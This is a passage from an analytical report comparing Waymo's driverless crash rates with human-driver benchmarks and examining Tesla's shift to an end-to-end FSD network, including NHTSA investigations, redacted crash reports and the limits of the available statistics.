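Junctions account for nearly half of the injury crashes avoided. Front-to-rear crashes improved least and now make up about half of those that remain.

In most of Waymo's rear-end injury crashes, the Waymo was probably the car in front. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined the federal crash reports of all operators and found that driverless cars rear-ended another vehicle about once for every eight times they were rear-ended. For human drivers the ratio is one to one. Jang's ratio comes from the more severe crashes of 2021 to 2024. If it also holds for Waymo's injury crashes, Waymo's cars hit the car ahead about 10 times and were hit from behind about 78 times. Human drivers would have had about 85 of each.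 On these figures, Waymo's cars are rear-ended about as often as human drivers, and nearly all of the improvement comes from running into the car ahead less often.

Hard braking could cause a car to be hit from behind more often, and Jang's ratio would then make the software look better than it is. Jang saw no sign of this in how often the cars were stationary at impact.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

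Waymo starts with police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It keeps only the data for passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars use, excluding freeways, and then makes three adjustments.

Waymo weights the human crash rate by where its own cars drive. Suppose a city has a quiet half with 2 crashes per million miles and a busy half with 6, and human drivers split their miles evenly between them, so the city average is 4. If Waymo does three quarters of its driving in the busy half, its benchmark is 5. The actual benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles, so a national average would be a poor substitute.

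Waymo next divides the police-reported human rate by 0.68, because the federal estimate is that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 instead of 3.77, and Waymo's reduction would still be 74%, down from 82%. The airbag and serious-injury benchmarks are not corrected this way, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are.

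Waymo also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two human drivers each go 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi fleet reports every crash that one of its cars is in, so its crash rate should be compared with the rate per driver. Nationally, that rate is about 1.8 times the number of crashes per mile, so using the lower figure for human drivers makes robotaxis look nearly twice as bad as they are.

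Waymo has published these methods in peer-reviewed papers, the latest of which covers 56.7 million miles. The newer totals use the same approach on more data.

### The IIHS comparison

IIHS reached a similar conclusion from crash reports that companies filed from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, about 22% of those on public roads with the automation engaged. Waymo had 64 of these in driverless operation over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% below the human rate of 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). With only 64 crashes, the 95% interval for the reduction is roughly 60% to 76%.

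The reduction in injury crashes was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. There were 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where the figure is based on few crashes.

The weak point is the judgement about what a reasonable person would report. Jang had a language model apply a similar written standard to the same kind of reports, and it classed 26.8% as possibly or definitely reportable, compared with 21.6% for IIHS. If IIHS had also classed 26.8% as reportable, Waymo's reduction would have been about 61%, so the reduction is fairly robust to the choice of standard.

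### Objections

Many of the human drivers in the benchmark are drunk, tired or in old cars, and critics would prefer a comparison with a sober driver in a modern one. Waymo replies that the useful question is how its cars change the roads as they are now, and that nobody knows how many miles sober drivers cover. Insurance data help show how much the age of the cars matters. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury than the overall driving population, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Compared with drivers of recent models, it had 86% and 90% fewer. Newer cars therefore explain very little of the gap, but the share due to alcohol is still unknown.

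Another objection is that robotaxis often drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Just over half of the driverless crashes in Jang's data involved an empty car. Jang found that 66% of fairly severe crashes injured someone when a human was driving, compared with 28% for driverless cars overall and 44% for driverless cars with a passenger. Empty cars therefore explain about 42% of the gap in injury rates between human drivers and driverless cars.

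Waymo argues that airbags fire whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injuries did. This is a good argument but an incomplete one. If carrying a passenger on every trip raised the injury rate in the proportion that Jang's figures suggest (0.44 to 0.28), Waymo's rate would be about 1.04 per million miles, and the reduction would be 72% instead of 82%. Also removing the correction for unreported crashes would lower the reduction to about 59%. Both adjustments are deliberately unfavorable to Waymo, and its advantage remains after them.

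The human benchmark does not match Waymo's driving in every respect. Waymo has no mileage data by time of day, although late-night driving is riskier, and none of its current cities has much snow. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' complaint that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. This limits where the result applies more than it undermines the result, since the human benchmark comes from the same areas. The comparison also excludes freeways, and therefore the entries into closed freeway lanes. Waymo researchers have built a freeway benchmark (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*), but Waymo says it has too few freeway miles to use it yet.

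Waymo counts a crash only if something touched its car while the car was in traffic. Crashes by human drivers are counted the same way in police data, so the rule is fair for comparing the two. But if a driver swerves around a stalled robotaxi and hits a cyclist, the crash isn't counted.

Some critics expect robotaxis to cause more crashes by adding traffic. Waymo answers that total driving would have to rise by more than 80% to cancel the benefit. This understates its case, because at 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, more than five robotaxi miles would have to replace each human mile before injury crashes increased.

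### Why strange failures barely change the rate

Human drivers crash largely because they are distracted, speeding, drunk or tired. Software has none of these problems, and it monitors every approach to a junction at once. Waymo could therefore get most of its reduction in crashes from ordinary driving, even if its cars handled unusual situations worse than people do.

Edge cases add very little to the injury crash count. Waymo's failures at school buses and closed freeway lanes caused no reported injuries, and its 16 collisions with gates and chains hurt nobody, so none of them affects the injury rate. Even a fault that did injure people might barely change the rate. Waymo says its cars drive over 4 million miles a week, or about 17 million a month. If a known, unfixed fault caused one injury crash a month, or 12 a year, the rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.73 per million miles, and the reduction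 would fall from 82% to 81%.

The published totals also make it hard to tell whether any change in the software helped. Through December 2025, Waymo had 0.71 injury crashes per million miles. Subtracting those totals from the ones in a later update gives about 61 injury crashes in the next 101 million miles, or 0.61 per million. A few of those miles were driven earlier, because Waymo added Atlanta between the two updates. The drop is small enough to be chance, and airbag crashes rose slightly, from 0.28 to about 0.32 per million miles.

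Waymo's count of serious crashes appears to have stayed at three, while human drivers would have had about 20 more. This may be real progress, but Waymo lists a crash as serious only once it has the police report, so some recent serious crashes may be missing.

Waymo pools all its software versions, so these figures can't separate the effect of a learned planner from that of better sensors, maps or hand-written checks. Waymo says, correctly, that pooling is normal practice in vehicle safety research and that splitting the miles would weaken the statistics. But as evidence about edge cases, the crash rate mainly sets a low upper limit on the harm they cause through collisions.

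### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026 a driverless Waymo struck a child within two blocks of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during morning drop-off. According to NHTSA (2026), the child ran across the street towards the school from behind a double-parked SUV. Other children, a crossing guard and several more double-parked vehicles were nearby. Waymo reported minor injuries.

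Waymo said its car braked hard as the child emerged and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Citing a peer-reviewed model, it also said a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

The comparison is plausible because it requires only a modest assumption about human reactions. Under constant braking, the distance a car covers is proportional to the drop in the square of its speed. With speeds in mph, that drop is 17² − 6² = 253 for the Waymo and 17² − 14² = 93 for the modelled driver, so the modelled driver would have braked over a little more than a third of the distance. With hard braking (0.8 g), the modelled driver would have started braking about a quarter of a second later than the Waymo.

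But the model seems to take the approach speed as given, and that speed matters a great deal. A car that began braking at the same spot from 15.9 mph (the square root of 253), little more than 1 mph slower than the Waymo, would have stopped just short of the child. A human driver who had noticed the crossing guard might have been going slower than 17 mph, although plenty of human drivers would have been going faster.

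NHTSA's investigation, opened on 28 January, is mostly about this earlier choice. The agency is examining whether the car was appropriately cautious given the school, the hour and the children nearby. It is also looking at how the software is meant to behave in school zones, whether it keeps to the speed limit there, and what the car did after the impact. The Cruise crash raised the same issue, since that car had sped up towards a pedestrian.

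This counts as one injury crash with a pedestrian in the statistics. Waymo's total of such crashes rose from five to seven between its December and June updates, while the number expected from human drivers rose from 66 to 93.

### Deaths and the miles they require

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so it takes far more driving to measure them. If a fleet's true rate is r deaths per mile, the chance of seeing none in m miles is e^(−rm). This falls to 5% when rm is about 3, so after m miles without a death, the 95% upper bound on the rate is

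r ≤ 3/m

In 2024, 39,345 people died on US roads over about 3.3 trillion miles, or 1.20 per 100 million miles. (The rate was 1.26 a year earlier.) Matching 1.20 with 95% confidence takes 3 / 1.20 × 100 million = 250 million miles without a death. Each death raises the requirement:

| Deaths so far | Upper bound on the expected number | Miles needed to match 1.20 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 250 million |
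| 1 | 4.7 | 395 million |
| 2 | 6.3 | 525 million |
| 3 | 7.8 | 646 million |

Waymo's 271.3 million miles would pass the test in the first row, but people have died in crashes involving its cars. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of vehicles that included an empty, stationary Waymo, killing a person in another car. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, hit the back of a Waymo, and a second vehicle then struck and killed him. Waymo does not seem to have been at fault in either crash, but the death rate for human drivers includes such crashes, so a fair comparison has to count them.

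Two deaths in 271.3 million miles is a rate of 0.74 per 100 million miles, which is below the national rate, but the upper bound of 2.3 is well above it. Waymo's cars could therefore be far safer than human drivers on this measure, or somewhat worse. Waymo accepts that it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it reports them only as part of its "serious injury or worse" category, where the evidence is much stronger.

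The national rate is a crude benchmark. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues found in *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment* that the rate of involvement in fatal crashes is 7.5 times higher in Memphis than in Boston, and 6.2 times higher on weekend nights than on weekday days. Most large urban areas are below the national average. If the right benchmark for Waymo's streets were 0.8 per 100 million miles, even a fleet with no deaths would need 375 million miles to show that it matched that rate.

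Software updates make it harder to measure a driverless fleet's death rate. If a release stays on the road for ten weeks at 4 million miles a week, it covers 40 million miles. With no deaths, the upper bound is 7.5 per 100 million miles, about six times the human rate. No single release is likely to stay in use long enough to show from deaths alone that it is as safe as human drivers. Combining the miles of successive releases makes sense only if each is at least as safe as the one before, but an update introduced the school bus fault, so a new release can be less safe in at least one situation. Waymo relies on testing before release to cover this gap. It has also simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Simulations of known crashes are useful evidence about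 the common causes of road deaths, but they cannot include kinds of crash that human drivers have never had.

### Other fleets

No other American fleet can be compared with human drivers in this way, because companies have to report their crashes but not their miles. For 2021 to 2024, IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise, 10 for Zoox and 10 for all remaining companies. These counts include crashes with and without a safety driver. Without mileage, Zoox's 10 crashes could mean that its fleet is very safe or that it is very small.

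Cruise disclosed some mileage in California. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared San Francisco fleets using about a million driverless miles for Waymo and three quarters of a million for Cruise, and found a higher crash rate for Cruise. Crash rates in the paper ranged from 14 to 64 per million miles across the groups, which included human ride-hail drivers, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the IIHS study. Different definitions of a crash probably explain most of that gap, so the figures are useful only for ranking the groups within the 2024 paper.

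Jang's method needs no mileage data because it compares crashes by type, as shares of each fleet's total. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path make up a quarter to a half as large a share of crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers, and the share of single-vehicle crashes is similarly small. These results agree with Waymo's figures, mostly because Waymo's cars account for 79% of the driverless crashes in the comparison. The total also depends on how companies fill in the report form. Cruise recorded its driverless cars as having a remote operator, so selecting only reports with no operator listed gives 455 Waymo crashes and one from all other companies combined.

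Even without Waymo, driverless cars were the striking vehicle in only about one in eight rear-end crashes, but the 95% interval runs from zero to nearly one in three. These comparisons exclude Baidu's large robotaxi service in China because Baidu files no reports on those cars with American regulators.

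## Tesla's change to an end-to-end system

Tesla replaced the hand-written city planner in its Full Self-Driving software (FSD) with a trained network in one major version, which it sent to cars that customers already owned. Most companies change their driving software in steps that outsiders can't see, so this is the nearest thing to a before-and-after test of the two designs. FSD in a customer's car is driver assistance, which a person has to supervise. Tesla's driverless robotaxis run on the same technology but count as an automated driving system (ADS).

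### The planner before version 12

Ashok Elluswamy, who led Tesla's planning team, explained the older design at *Tesla AI Day 2021*. Neural networks turned video from eight cameras into a three-dimensional description of the road, which gave the positions of kerbs, lane lines and other vehicles, and the vehicles' speeds. The planner used this description to choose the car's movements for the next 10 to 15 seconds.

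The planner began with a rough search, using simple physics to simulate thousands of options. In one example, the car had to change lanes twice before a left turn. An early lane change needed harsh braking, while a late one took the car past neighbouring cars but risked missing the turn. The planner picked an option based on safety, comfort and how easily the car would make the turn. That option defined a corridor of free space, and an optimiser then adjusted a smooth path inside it to lower a set of penalties, such as those for closeness to obstacles, travel time and discomfort. Look's best textbook planner works in much the same way.

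Tesla's software also ran the planner for every relevant road user nearby. On a narrow street lined with parked cars, the Tesla had no room to pull over, but an oncoming car was slow enough to do so, so the Tesla kept going. A second oncoming car was faster. The software computed one plan in which that driver gave way and another in which the driver came through. It rated the second as more likely, and the Tesla started to pull over. When the driver gave way, the Tesla set off again.

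Hand-written planning could handle some fairly subtle negotiation, but Elluswamy's main worry was computing time in crowded, disorderly traffic. In a parking demonstration, a standard search examined 400,000 positions before it found a way into the space. Following the navigation route cut this to 22,000, and using a trained network to guide the search cut it to 288.

Tesla planned to put a learned planner beside the explicit one and leave the final commands to explicit code. By 2022 it seems to have done something like this. *Tesla autopilot planning* (2023), a set of technical notes, describes learned proposals that narrowed the planner's search. CleanTechnica's *Similarities Between Tesla FSD And Cruise, Argo AI, & Waymo* relays a summary in which the car chose among many candidate paths every 50 milliseconds. The car scored them with collision and comfort checks and with a network trained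 on cases where drivers had intervened. The system before the end-to-end change was therefore a hybrid of learned components and a lot of hand-written code.

### What version 12 replaced

Tesla's release note for version 12, quoted in Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving*, described a single network for city streets, trained on millions of video clips, "replacing over 300k lines of explicit C++ code". *Tesla Full Self-Driving (FSD) / Autopilot*, an independent technical summary, dates the first release of version 12 to November 2023. Most customers got it in early 2024. Highway driving stayed on the older software until version 12.5, which the same summary dates to August 2024.

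Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, demonstrated the new software on a drive in August 2023. According to InsideEVs, he said that version 11 contained explicit code for roundabouts and that version 12 had "basically none of that". During the drive, the car slowed at a stop sign but didn't stop completely. Notebookcheck reported that Musk said barely 5% of drivers come to a full stop, so the car may have learned this from people.

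Version 13, in November 2024, ran only on cars with Tesla's newer computer, and version 14, in October 2025, used a network ten times larger. Owners of older cars had to wait much longer for improvements (Fortune, 2025).

It isn't clear how much hand-written code remains on the car. *Tesla FSD Production Deployment* puts it at 2,000 to 3,000 lines, which only start and manage the networks, but this is a secondary account and Tesla may count differently.

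### How the current version works

Wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025) contains a translation of a long post by Elluswamy that lists the inputs. The network receives camera video, the navigation route, the car's speed and other motion data, and sound. Most of this is video. If the software divides each image into patches of 25 pixels and keeps 30 seconds of history, the number of patches is

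7 cameras × 36 frames a second × 30 seconds × 5,000,000 pixels / 25 ≈ 1.5 billion

Elluswamy rounds the total to 2 billion. The network reduces all this to two numbers, the next steering command and the next acceleration or braking command. Elluswamy (2026) said in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* that the car issues commands 36 times a second.

With so many inputs and so few outputs, a network can easily learn to rely on the wrong cue, like the dashboard light in the experiment on causal confusion. Elluswamy calls this one of the main difficulties and says Tesla addresses it with data. Together, Tesla's cars drive about 500 years' worth of hours every day, mostly with people at the wheel. At an average of 30 mph, that would be about 130 million miles a day. In the earlier example with a million kinds of rare event, each occurring once in 10 billion miles, Tesla's fleet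 would meet 63% of the kinds within 11 weeks.

Tesla can't store all of that driving, so software has to select what to keep. *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (Elluswamy, 2025) describes three ways to do this: explicit triggers, small networks that look for particular scenes, and comparisons between the model's predictions and what then happened. A trigger for school buses finds only school buses. The comparisons can catch events nobody anticipated, but they probably miss cases where the model and the human driver make the same mistake. Tesla's advantage in the long tail therefore depends on both how many miles its customers drive and how well it searches the data.

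The same network can also output the positions of objects, the state of traffic lights, a 3D reconstruction of the scene and explanations in words. Engineers use these outputs for debugging, and the car can drive without them. Elluswamy said in 2025 that they also give some guarantee of the system's safety. That seems optimistic, because a correct description doesn't show that the model used it to steer. Wagner and colleagues found that other driving models often planned a path that didn't match their written reasoning.

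Tesla trained a second network to simulate driving for tests. It takes recent video and the car's commands and generates what all the cameras would see next. The driving network responds to that video with new commands, and the cycle repeats. Engineers can replay an old failure with newer software, or change a scene so that another car cuts across the Tesla's path. In one replay, the newer software kept further away from a pedestrian with a dog. The simulated street was missing its stop sign, which Elluswamy called unimportant because the test was about the pedestrian. The missing sign would have been a serious error in a test of junctions, though.

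The simulator learned from the same selected data as the driving network, according to the translated post, so it may be least realistic in the situations Tesla has recorded least. One safeguard, described in the 2026 talk, is that the simulator can use information that the driving network never receives.

Some hand-written code remains in training. Asked by an audience member whether the simulator penalises collisions, Elluswamy said that it does, and that the penalty can come from either a model or explicit collision checks. Neither talk mentions a hand-written check on the path while the car is driving, like the one Waymo describes. Tesla's cars have separate active safety features, but the talks don't explain whether those can overrule FSD.

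### Puddles, chickens and geese

Tesla's case for the new design rests on a few examples that Elluswamy repeats. In one, a large puddle covers the car's lane on a two-way road, and the car can avoid it by using the oncoming lane. That is normally a bad idea, but here the view ahead is clear and nobody is coming. Elluswamy calls such choices "mini-trolley problems", according to Teslarati, and argues that engineers can't write down every trade-off. Even simple braking involves a trade-off, because stopping early for an obstacle is slow and stopping late is uncomfortable, and the right balance changes with speed.

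In another example, the car waits for the last of a group of chickens to cross the road. In a different one, an empty car using Tesla's remote parking feature backs up and drives around a group of geese that are standing still. The difference between the two groups is visible in how the birds move their legs, and Elluswamy asked whether a modular system would need a "chicken leg detector".

The puddle is the weaker example because a cost function with terms for water depth, visibility and oncoming traffic could produce the same decision. The rule-based planner RAD already enters oncoming lanes when something blocks the way. Elluswamy would reply that each new term interacts with all the others. That is true, but engineers have to handle those interactions only if the situation matters enough to include.

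The birds are a better argument for the end-to-end system. An object list that labels both groups "animal, stationary" leaves out the difference between geese that are waiting and chickens that are about to cross, just as the parked van's hazard lights were left out. But this isn't an argument against a learned planner with a hand-written check on its final path, because a collision check would have allowed both manoeuvres.

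In the third example, a safety claim, a car ahead lost control on a highway, hit the barrier and bounced back towards the Tesla's lane. FSD began braking at roughly 4 metres per second squared, about half of full braking, before the other car touched the barrier. Cruise's software failed to make this kind of inference in October 2023, when it didn't slow down as two nearby road users were about to collide.

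A clip like this proves that the software can do something at least once, but not how often. If FSD handled flocks of birds well only one time in five, and Tesla's fleet met 1,000 flocks a month, Tesla would have 200 good clips a month to choose from.

Early hard braking can also lead to rear-end collisions, a risk the clip doesn't show. If FSD braked this hard for every odd lane change, and one in a hundred would otherwise have ended in a crash, it would make 99 needless hard stops for each useful one. Drivers had complained of needless braking with the older software. According to The Robot Report, NHTSA told Tesla in May 2022 that it had 758 complaints about "phantom braking", which is sudden braking for no visible reason. The clips also don't show what version 11 would have done in the same scene, so they can't show that the new design caused the success.

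### Tesla's own safety figures

In the 2026 talk, Elluswamy showed the average distance between collisions across Tesla's fleet and said that, over billions of miles, FSD was at least twice as safe as manual driving, both on highways and on other roads. The manual figures came from Tesla's own cars, which reduces the bias from comparing new cars with old ones, and separating highways from other roads reduces bias further.

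However, drivers still choose when to turn FSD on. Suppose the software and human drivers are equally safe on every street, with one crash per 2 million miles on easy city streets and one per 500,000 miles on hard ones. People use FSD mostly on the easy streets.

| | Easy miles | Hard miles | Crashes | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSD | 9 million | 1 million | 4.5 + 2 = 6.5 | 1.5 million |
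| Manual driving | 4 million | 6 million | 2 + 12 = 14 | 0.7 million |

In this example, FSD looks more than twice as safe even though it is assumed to make no difference. Real drivers probably differ less in where they use it, and FSD may well prevent some crashes. But Tesla would have to publish figures by type of street, weather and time of day to rule this explanation out.

The figure also measures the combined performance of FSD and the driver supervising it. If FSD heads for a parked lorry and the driver swerves to avoid it, the mile counts as crash-free. A supervised system can therefore have a good crash record and still make errors that would be disastrous without a driver.

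Critics have made similar objections to Tesla's other claims of progress. Fortune reported that the news site Electrek called Musk's praise for FSD's "exponential" improvement misleading. It added that 724 highway miles between interventions was far short of the 17,311 miles last reported for Waymo. Such rates aren't a sound basis for ranking companies, but a system that needs an intervention every 724 miles isn't reliable enough for a driverless service.

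### Sun glare, fog and missing warnings

NHTSA opened an investigation of FSD in October 2024 after crashes in poor visibility, and upgraded it to an engineering analysis in March 2026. The investigation examines whether FSD detects when its view is too poor and warns the driver in time (NHTSA, 2026). Just Auto reported that NHTSA had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal, and was considering whether to include six more. In several of the crashes, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

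The upgraded investigation covers 3.2 million cars, up from 2.4 million. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* lists sun glare and fog among the conditions, and reports that Tesla may have under-reported related crashes. Tesla updated its detection of poor visibility, but Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. The latest public step seems to be NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a 2 July letter asking Tesla for more data.

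The warning matters because drivers take time to react. At 60 mph a car covers about 27 metres a second, so a driver who needs two to three seconds to respond travels 54 to 80 metres before braking. A driver who has watched FSD perform well for months may take longer to respond.

This investigation provides little evidence about learned planning. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021 and relying on cameras alone, which probably matters more in fog than the type of planner does. Elluswamy argues that cameras supply enough information because people drive with their eyes. But people also slow down when they can't see, and NHTSA is investigating whether the system recognises when it can't. The investigation covers both "FSD Beta" and "FSD (Supervised)". Tesla used the name Beta for version 11 and the first releases of version 12, so the nine crashes may include both designs.

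### Red lights and oncoming lanes

In October 2025 NHTSA opened another investigation, covering about 2.9 million cars, into traffic violations by Teslas using FSD. It began with 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to TribLive. In six of the reports, a Tesla with FSD on ran a red light at a junction and collided with other vehicles. NHTSA also described cases in which FSD seemed to change into an opposing lane with little notice to the driver.

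By 3 December, when NHTSA sent Tesla its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), the count had reached 80 (62 owner complaints, 14 reports from Tesla and four from the media), according to 32cars.ru's *NHTSA widens investigation into Tesla’s FSD after 80 traffic-law violations*. Tesla's answers were due in January 2026. NHTSA has announced neither a recall nor the closure of its investigation.

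Red lights are an everyday situation, and once the software has detected one, a few lines of code can forbid the car to enter the junction. NHTSA is examining whether FSD can detect the signal, show it to the driver and respond to it. This could help to locate the fault, because a car that displays a red light and drives on has not simply failed to detect it. But in an end-to-end model, the display may come from a side output that has little influence on the steering. Cercola and colleagues found something similar in Alpamayo, whose internal representation contained the position of an obstacle that the car then drove into.

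A planner that never crosses the centre line will wait behind the puddle. One that has learned to go around it may sometimes cross at the wrong time. The same learned flexibility may therefore explain the opposing-lane reports, though NHTSA hasn't published a cause. Its complaint counts also don't show whether version 11 entered opposing lanes less often, because they depend on how many people use the software and how willing they are to write to the agency.

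### Crash reports with the descriptions blacked out

Carmakers must report certain serious crashes to NHTSA if a driver-assistance system was on within 30 seconds of the impact. Tesla has filed nearly 4,000 of these reports, about 85% of the industry's total, according to *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026). Lambert accepts that Tesla's systems probably also drive the most miles, so a large total isn't alarming by itself.

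In almost every crash report, Tesla redacts the description, the software version and whether the system was meant to work on that road, treating all three as confidential business information. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their descriptions.

The public version also doesn't separate FSD from Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system, which mainly keeps the car in its lane and at a distance from the vehicle ahead. Lambert matches the reports to news stories by place, time and type of car. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) gives a count of 236 crashes for July 2026, up from 135 in March. Four of the July crashes were fatal and killed seven people. Without mileage data, we can't tell whether the 75% rise reflects more driving with the systems on, worse driving, or both.

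One of the July crashes shows how hard it can be to infer which system was in use. A Tesla in Maryland turned left at 20 mph across the path of a motorcycle, and three people died. Autopilot isn't designed to turn at junctions, which suggests the car was running FSD. But the driver may have switched the system off and made the turn by hand, and the crash would still have been reported if the system had been on at any point in the previous 30 seconds.

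The fatal crash reported in Lambert (2026), *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, is just as hard to interpret. In August 2026 a Tesla in New Jersey left the road, crossed the grass median, hit a tree and then struck an oncoming SUV, killing the SUV's driver. Police said the Tesla's driver had lost control, while Tesla's report lists the assistance as "Verified Engaged". Both accounts could be accurate. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported further cases in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*.

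A crash in Texas shows why the software shouldn't be blamed for every crash that happens while it is on. A Tesla drove into a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode the system, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. News reports differ on which product was involved, even though federal investigators examined the crash. Law360 calls it Autopilot, while Campbell (2026), in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, calls it FSD.

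### Two cars that stood still

Two of the crashes that Electrek matched in 2026 happened in October 2025. On the evening of 6 October, a Tesla stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Florida, and a lorry pushed it into a second lorry. On 31 October, shortly after 3 am, another Tesla stopped on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona, and a pickup hit it from behind. Both drivers died. In its reports, Tesla gave the speed of both cars as 0 mph and verified that driver assistance was on (Popa, 2026, *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*).

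The system may have stopped the car because the driver was no longer responding to its warnings, or it may have braked for something that wasn't there. The driver may also have braked. A car takes about 16 seconds to slow gently from 70 mph to a halt, so assistance could have been on within the 30-second window even if the driver stopped the car. Tesla's description would probably settle the question, but it is one of the fields Tesla blacked out.

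If the system did stop because the driver was unresponsive, the failure resembles robotaxi failures in which the car stopped as a planned safety response but in a dangerous place. A car that can change lanes by itself could in principle move to the hard shoulder first. That takes longer and needs a clear gap, so an engineer might still prefer a quick stop in some cases. But a dark, stationary car on a freeway at night is very hard for other drivers to notice in time.

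Both cars were 2020 Model 3s. Tesla began installing its newer computer in March 2023, so neither car could have run version 13 or 14 unless its owner had replaced the hardware. The crashes are therefore poor evidence about Tesla's latest software, and they may not have involved FSD.

The Netherlands approved FSD (Supervised) in April 2026, but its vehicle authority sealed its safety review at Tesla's request, Popa reports.

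### The robotaxi and the school-zone petition

Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with safety monitors in the cars. By the time of Elluswamy's talk in early February 2026, some cars were carrying passengers with no monitor. On 3 September 2026 Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, into service in Austin. The same day, NHTSA opened a query into how Tesla had certified that the Cybercabs meet federal safety standards (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

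The record of robotaxis without a supervising driver would be much better evidence about the software than the record of customers' cars. But Tesla doesn't publish its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't yet calculate its robotaxi crash rate. Information about remote takeovers is just as scarce. Neither of Elluswamy's talks mentions remote staff, and California's new reports on stuck cars don't cover Tesla's service in Texas. If remote staff often help the cars, they are doing some of the supervising driver's work out of public view.

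On 23 September 2026 NHTSA received a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis break the speed limit in active school zones. The agency opened a review on 9 October covering an estimated 1,000 cars, according to its *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026). The evidence is one complaint and three videos, with no crashes. At this stage NHTSA is only deciding whether to grant the petition, though Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026) calls the review a probe.

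Three videos can't show how common the behaviour is. If it is common, it would be an odd weakness, because a rule to keep to the speed limit is easy to write once the software knows the limit. Knowing whether a school zone is active is harder, since that may depend on a flashing light, the time and the school calendar. A network that learns from people may also learn to speed, just as it learned to roll through stop signs. Tesla hasn't said whether a hand-written cap limits the robotaxi's speed. NHTSA is asking a similar question about Waymo's car in Santa Monica, so the problem isn't unique to end-to-end models.

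### Can anyone compare before with after?

The public record doesn't show whether Tesla's end-to-end system, introduced in version 12, handles edge cases better than version 11 did. Tesla hides the software version in its crash reports, which also combine two products. Its safety figures don't separate the two versions, and neither do the federal investigations. Volunteers log the version they are using, but they choose which drives to record.

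Several other things changed at about the same time. Tesla had removed radar, and in 2023 it began fitting a faster computer, which later versions required. More people used FSD each year, probably in more places. Drivers' supervision may also have changed, which could hide a real improvement in the software. If the old software made a dangerous error every 100 miles and drivers missed one in 10,000 of them, there would be one crash per million miles. If the new software makes one every 1,000 miles, but drivers have relaxed and miss one in 1,000, the crash rate is the same even though the software makes a tenth as many dangerous errors.

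Tesla itself could estimate the new network's effect on crashes much more accurately by comparing city and highway driving. For several months in 2024, version 12 used the network on city streets and the old code on highways, so the same cars, computers and owners were using both designs. If city crashes fell from 1.0 to 0.7 per million miles after the change while the highway rate fell by 10%, the highway figure would suggest that something other than the network, such as more careful drivers, accounts for a 10% fall. City crashes would then have fallen to 0.9 without the network, so the network would account for the further fall from 0.9 to 0.7, or about 22%. This still assumes that owners didn't start using FSD on harder streets once it had improved.

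Crashes are too rare to reveal much about unusual scenes, so a comparison of edge cases would need the simulator. Tesla could run the last hand-written version and the first end-to-end version through the same recorded scenes, since both take camera video as input. The value of the result would depend on the choice of scenes. Suppose both versions fail in 10% of rare scenes, independently of each other. If engineers test only scenes where the old version failed, the new one will pass about 90% of them without being any better. Elluswamy's replays of past failures are a sensible way to check a repair, but they have this weakness as evidence of overall progress. A fair set would also include scenes that the old version handled well, because an update can break those, as Waymo's did at school buses.

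As a smaller step, NHTSA could publish the software version for each of the nearly 4,000 crashes, along with the miles each version drove on city streets and on highways. The agency already receives the version, though Tesla redacts it from the public reports. This would let outsiders test Tesla's claim of improvement without revealing how the network works.
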